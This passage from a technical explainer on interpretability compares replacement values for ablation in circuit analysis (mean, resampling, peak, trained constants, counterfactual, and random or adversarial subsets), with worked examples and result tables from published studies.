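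The four-input network shows why step 4 is necessary. Here the activations move toward the mean of all four, [0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25]:

| Natural activation | t = 0 | t = 1/3 | t = 2/3 | t = 1 | Straight line at t = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

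For both class-A activations, the curve departs from the line by a third of the total change. For both class-B activations, the curve is straight, so a researcher who tested only class B would find no problem in step 3. Step 4 reveals the problem for every input, because the average natural score is 0.1875 while the score at the mean is 0.

The mean can be a good constant even when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the output is a³ and the activation is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Starting from +1, the output halfway to the mean is 0.125, whereas a straight line would give 0.5. A gradient estimate of the change from +1 to the mean is −3, but the true change is −1. The output at the mean is still 0, which equals the average output, so no other constant gives a smaller squared error. A researcher can therefore use the mean in this case, but should not trust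 gradient estimates of the effect.

If step 4 gives a clear gap, later computation is nonlinear over the range of the inserted activations, and the result of mean ablation can't be used in place of the average result of resampling. The gap doesn't show whether the component matters or which later step causes it. Repeating the check with frozen normalisation scales would show how much of the gap comes from normalisation.

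A component can also pass both tests even though another constant works better than its mean. In the earlier example with slopes of 1 and 3, every curve is a straight line and every Jensen gap is zero, but a constant of 0.8 does much better than the mean. The tests miss this because they are run on each prompt separately, while the best constant depends on how the slopes differ between prompts.

The gradient of the average loss at the mean can reveal such a difference. In this example it is −8, so a higher constant would give a lower average loss. A gradient of zero would not rule out a better constant further from the mean.

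A circuit test replaces many activations at once, so it is not enough for each component to pass the check separately. In the earlier example, the output, which is the product of two activations, responds linearly to either one alone. But when both move halfway to their means of zero, the output falls from 1 to 0.25 instead of 0.5. The researcher therefore has to move all the ablated activations together and, in step 4, take all their replacements from a single prompt each time to preserve the relationships between them.

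## Other replacement values and what each assumes

If a component has a clear Jensen gap, a researcher can insert a value other than the mean. In a circuit test, they can also ablate only part of what lies outside the circuit. Each alternative makes its own assumption about later computation.

### The case for resampling

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to prefer resampling over zero and mean ablation. The causal scrubbing method resamples every component that an explanation treats as irrelevant.

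Their first reason is that zero and the mean may be far from every activation the model produces. They call this departure from the natural distribution unprincipled and warn that it could make the ablated model perform worse or better than it should.

They also argue that the effect of mean ablation on measured performance is unpredictable, using the example of a regression model, which outputs a number. Suppose one module has no influence on the output at any of its natural activations, but replacing its activation with the mean, which never occurs naturally, raises the output by 1. If the right answer is 10 and the intact model outputs 12, mean ablation raises the squared error from 4 to 9 and the module looks useful. If the intact model outputs 8, mean ablation lowers the error from 4 to 1 and the module looks harmful. Resampling correctly leaves both outputs unchanged.

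In the earlier notation, V is zero here but the Jensen gap is not. This is the case that most favours resampling. Comparing the ablated output with the intact model's output, as Li and Janson do, would prevent an apparent improvement, but the module would still look important in both cases.

The remaining reason is that a constant removes variation the model may need. Chan and colleagues imagine a model with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. The model normally relies on M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero and mean ablation both suggest that M2 does nothing. Resampling M2 makes performance much worse, because the model keeps using M2's output, which is now wrong.

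Chan and colleagues call this example somewhat unrealistic, but it shows a disagreement about what importance means. Li and Janson judge a component's importance by how well the model could do without it, and the model does almost as well without M2. Chan and colleagues still count M2 as important because the intact model's performance depends on it.

Li and Janson agree that dropout gives zero a clear meaning. A model trained with dropout learns to treat zero as missing information, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the model harder to interpret, and retraining with dropout would produce a different model from the one under study.

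### What resampling costs

A resampled activation is natural by itself, but it can still cause spoofing, and it rarely fits the components that the researcher left unchanged. Li and Janson argue that almost any internal intervention produces an unnatural combination of activations, because neurons in the same layer nearly determine one another's values.

Being on distribution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good replacement. An unnatural combination of activations is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream with its value on another prompt, all later activations are natural, but the model produces the output for that other prompt.

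When researchers resample several components, they must also decide whether to take all the new values from one other prompt or each from a different prompt. In the earlier product example, A and B always have the same sign, so the output is always 1. It stays 1 if both new values come from one other prompt, but if they come from separate prompts, it is −1 half the time and the expected squared error is 2.

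Chan and colleagues consider both choices reasonable and think they test slightly different hypotheses. By default, they use one input for all the irrelevant activations that feed into the same important part of the network, and separate inputs for different parts. They don't sample every activation separately, partly because the result would depend on how the researcher divides up the network. They also think the values should keep some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which ones matter.

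Compared with mean ablation, resampling can raise the loss much more for circuits than for single components. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under each ablation method. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the best circuit with trained constants had a loss 32% lower than the best one with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The loss under resampling was about three times the loss under mean ablation. For single components, the average gap under resampling was only about 1.4 times the gap under mean ablation.

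### The most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which replaces an activation with its most common value. They suggest that a neuron has a resting value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to the neuron, and that moving away from this value adds noise. The mean can differ from the resting value when the activations are skewed or have several peaks.

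Suppose an activation is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 1 and its distribution peaks at 0. If later layers output 1 when the activation exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, replacing the activation with the mean makes the output 1 on every input. The expected squared error in the output is 0.9 with the mean and 0.1 with the peak. If later layers pass the activation on unchanged, the mean is slightly better, with an error of 9 compared with 10 for the peak. The argument for using the peak therefore depends on later computation being nonlinear.

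To find the peak, Pochinkov and colleagues sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output before the head's last weight matrix. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% in three text models and an image classifier (ViT), using three random seeds. They measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of text or 1,000 images. With half the neurons ablated, the losses were:

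| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
| ViT | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Compared with the mean, the peak reduced the added loss by 19% in OPT and 15% in Mistral, though the difference in Mistral is about as large as the reported uncertainty. In ViT, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results. Small differences are expected because Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these neurons have a roughly symmetric distribution around zero, where peak, mean and zero coincide. The peak could matter more for the minority with skewed or two-peaked distributions, but they didn't test those neurons separately.

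With 90% of the neurons ablated, the ranking changed. In RoBERTa, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss, 11.32, compared with 13.53 for the peak. By then, RoBERTa's accuracy had fallen from 73% to about 11% at best, so the ranking is weak evidence of which value best represents missing information. The resampling method also wasn't typical of circuit research, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels instead of other prompts for the same task.

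Peak ablation chooses each coordinate's peak separately, so when the activation is a vector, the replacement can be one that never occurs. If a head outputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) equally often, the most common value of every coordinate is 0, but the head never outputs (0, 0, 0). If a single coordinate has two equally high peaks, choosing either one inserts the information associated with that peak.

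### Several trained constants

In Li and Janson's test of whether a component only sorts inputs into k classes, the researcher trains constants a₁, …, aₖ to minimise

E[min over j of L(X, aⱼ)]

where L(X, aⱼ) is the loss on input X when aⱼ replaces the activation.

A low loss alone doesn't prove that there are classes. If the activation is spread evenly between −1 and +1 and later layers pass it on unchanged, the best k constants are evenly spaced and leave an expected squared error of 1/(3k²). Four constants therefore remove 94% of the error that one constant leaves, even though the activation has no classes. If the component did sort inputs into four classes, the error would drop sharply to almost zero at k = 4 instead of shrinking gradually.

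The constant also depends on the loss, so it can contain information about the correct output that the component didn't. To guard against this, a researcher could assign each input to a class using only the component's original activation, then check whether the loss stays low.

Li and Janson describe a related test of the claim that only part of a vector matters. The test keeps the activation's projection onto a chosen subspace and replaces the perpendicular component with a trained constant. This assumes that later layers need no variation outside the subspace, but not that they are linear.

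### Trained constants and matched prompts in circuit searches

Li and Janson also compared circuits that researchers had found by hand with circuits from an automatic search on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. With trained constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than.

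Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the manual circuits look worse than they are. This is plausible, since researchers chose those circuits after studying the mechanism in detail. But trained constants could also narrow the difference by helping weaker circuits more than stronger ones.

Li and Janson train the constants together with the mask that selects the edges, so the constants suit the circuit. This took too much compute for the MIB benchmark, in which Mueller and colleagues compared replacements. They instead trained the constants first, then inserted them into edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate described earlier to edges.

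That estimate uses the slope at the original activation, so it doesn't account for how the model behaves at the constant itself, which is what the constant is trained to improve. MIB therefore doesn't test optimal ablation in the form Li and Janson propose.

MIB's constants are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss on the task, while Li and Janson's are trained to keep the ablated model's predictions close to the intact model's. Li and Janson warn that scoring against the right answers can favour a circuit that beats the full model by leaving out mechanisms the model uses.

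MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and reports the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness. A score of 0 is best. Trained constants have results in four settings, all with the same search method:

| Setting | Counterfactual | Mean | Trained constants | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
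| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual ablation also beat mean ablation in all eight settings that had no results for trained constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which gives an advantage to circuits found with the same method.

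Counterfactual ablation doesn't have this advantage in the last row. That row uses a model that the developers trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and the score is the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside it. The mean and the trained constants did slightly better than counterfactual ablation. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that counterfactual ablation leads in the other rows partly because of how MIB tests circuits.

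Counterfactual ablation is useful for isolating a chosen difference between two prompts. For Greater-Than, researchers change the first year so that it ends in "01", which makes almost every completion valid and removes the lower limit on the answer. The matched prompt therefore defines the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if an IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. Components that do the same thing on both prompts won't show up in counterfactual ablation.

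### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

The tests so far ablate everything outside the circuit at once, which lets errors cancel. Suppose one part outside the circuit adds 5 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a search will discard both, although ablating either one alone would shift the logit by 5. A better constant doesn't prevent this, because it can happen even in a linear network, where the mean is already the best constant for each part.

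Such cancellation could explain the small circuit that Drori found for a nonsense task. The remedy that a commenter suggested under the post works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses which parts to keep.
2. For each of the other parts, a random draw or an adversary decides whether to ablate it. The adversary is an optimiser that looks for the combination with the highest loss.
3. The circuit passes if the output stays close to the intact model's output for every combination tried.

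Ablation can also be partial. If the replacement is the mean μ, an activation A becomes mA + (1 − m)μ, where m can be any value from 0 to 1.

The method comes from parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and looks for the few that the network needs on a given input. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, explain why it isn't enough to remove all the other pieces together. Someone could build small expert networks that each do one task, then add a final piece equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The pieces would add up to the original network, and each expert would be enough for its task, but the experts could have nothing to do with how the network works. Requiring that the unused pieces can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, rules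 this out.

Checking every combination is impossible. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore test random ones. A learned function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input, and the piece is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully in place, while a piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Training rewards outputs close to the original network's and penalises high importance values.

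Random combinations were too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that an adversary could still choose values of r that made the output worse than random guessing. They added an adversary to the training and decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

One of their examples is the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways, once with all other pieces removed together and once with random and adversarial removal. The probabilities of "her" were:

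| Search method | Pieces kept | All others removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others removed together | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two readable pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. They are enough to produce "her", and they predict it more confidently than the full model does. But they don't suppress other pathways that favour different words, so the prediction collapses when an adversary chooses which other pieces to leave active. Random removal did not reveal this problem. A search that used only random removal kept 14 pieces, and its result also collapsed under adversarial removal.

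Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much published work that finds circuits by learning masks. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since they tested pieces of weight matrices rather than the attention heads and neurons in most published circuits. The collapse refutes the claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant to the prediction, but not the weaker claim that the six pieces are sufficient with everything else removed.

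Explanations of single prompts could be combined if they passed the stricter test. If one set of pieces explains one prompt and another set explains a second prompt, the two sets together should work on both. For either prompt, adding the other set only leaves some unneeded pieces in place, and the test already covers that case.

An unrestricted adversary can be too strict, however. Suppose 100 unused parts each add a small amount of noise to a logit, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so that the total is zero. Removing each part at random with probability 1/2 typically moves the logit by about 0.5. An adversary that removes only the negative parts moves it by 5, although each part contributes only 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem by making the adversary use the same r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit noise whose sign changes from one input to the next.

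The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness for the combinations researchers are likely to use in practice, such as when editing a model.

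They also say that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. In one sense the choice remains, because removing a piece of a weight matrix sets that piece's contribution to the layer's output to zero. If later layers rely on the piece's average contribution, full removal eliminates that average, as zero ablation does.

A researcher can also keep the ablation method fixed and search for the worst inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for prompts on which a circuit's output under resample ablation differed most from the full model's. The IOI and docstring circuits both failed to match the full model on some prompts. Unlike a search over subsets, which finds parts whose effects cancel, this search finds prompts that an average score hides.

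### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question | Replacement | Assumption about later computation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the component's variation within a task matter? | Task mean | Nearly linear, with a slope unrelated to the activation | The mean produces a definite but wrong answer |
| How well could the model do without the component's information? | One trained constant | Some constant can stand for missing information | The constant itself improves the output |
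| Does the intact model use the component's value? | Resampled activation | It can combine the new value sensibly with the original context | The model moves toward another input's answer |
| What distinguishes two matched prompts? | Counterfactual activation | Its response to the swap depends little on the surrounding context | Shared mechanisms stay hidden |
| What is needed to produce the behaviour from scratch? | Zero | Zero means that the component is absent | Losing a fixed offset looks like losing information |
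| What happens when the component is at rest? | Most common value | It treats the peak as a resting state | Separate peaks form a vector that never occurs |
| Does the component only sort inputs into classes? | Several trained constants | Activations within a class have the same effect | A continuous quantity looks like a set of classes |
| Is everything outside the circuit irrelevant? | Any of these, in random or adversarial subsets | Unused parts have little effect in any combination | Random subsets miss cancellation; an adversary exploits noise |
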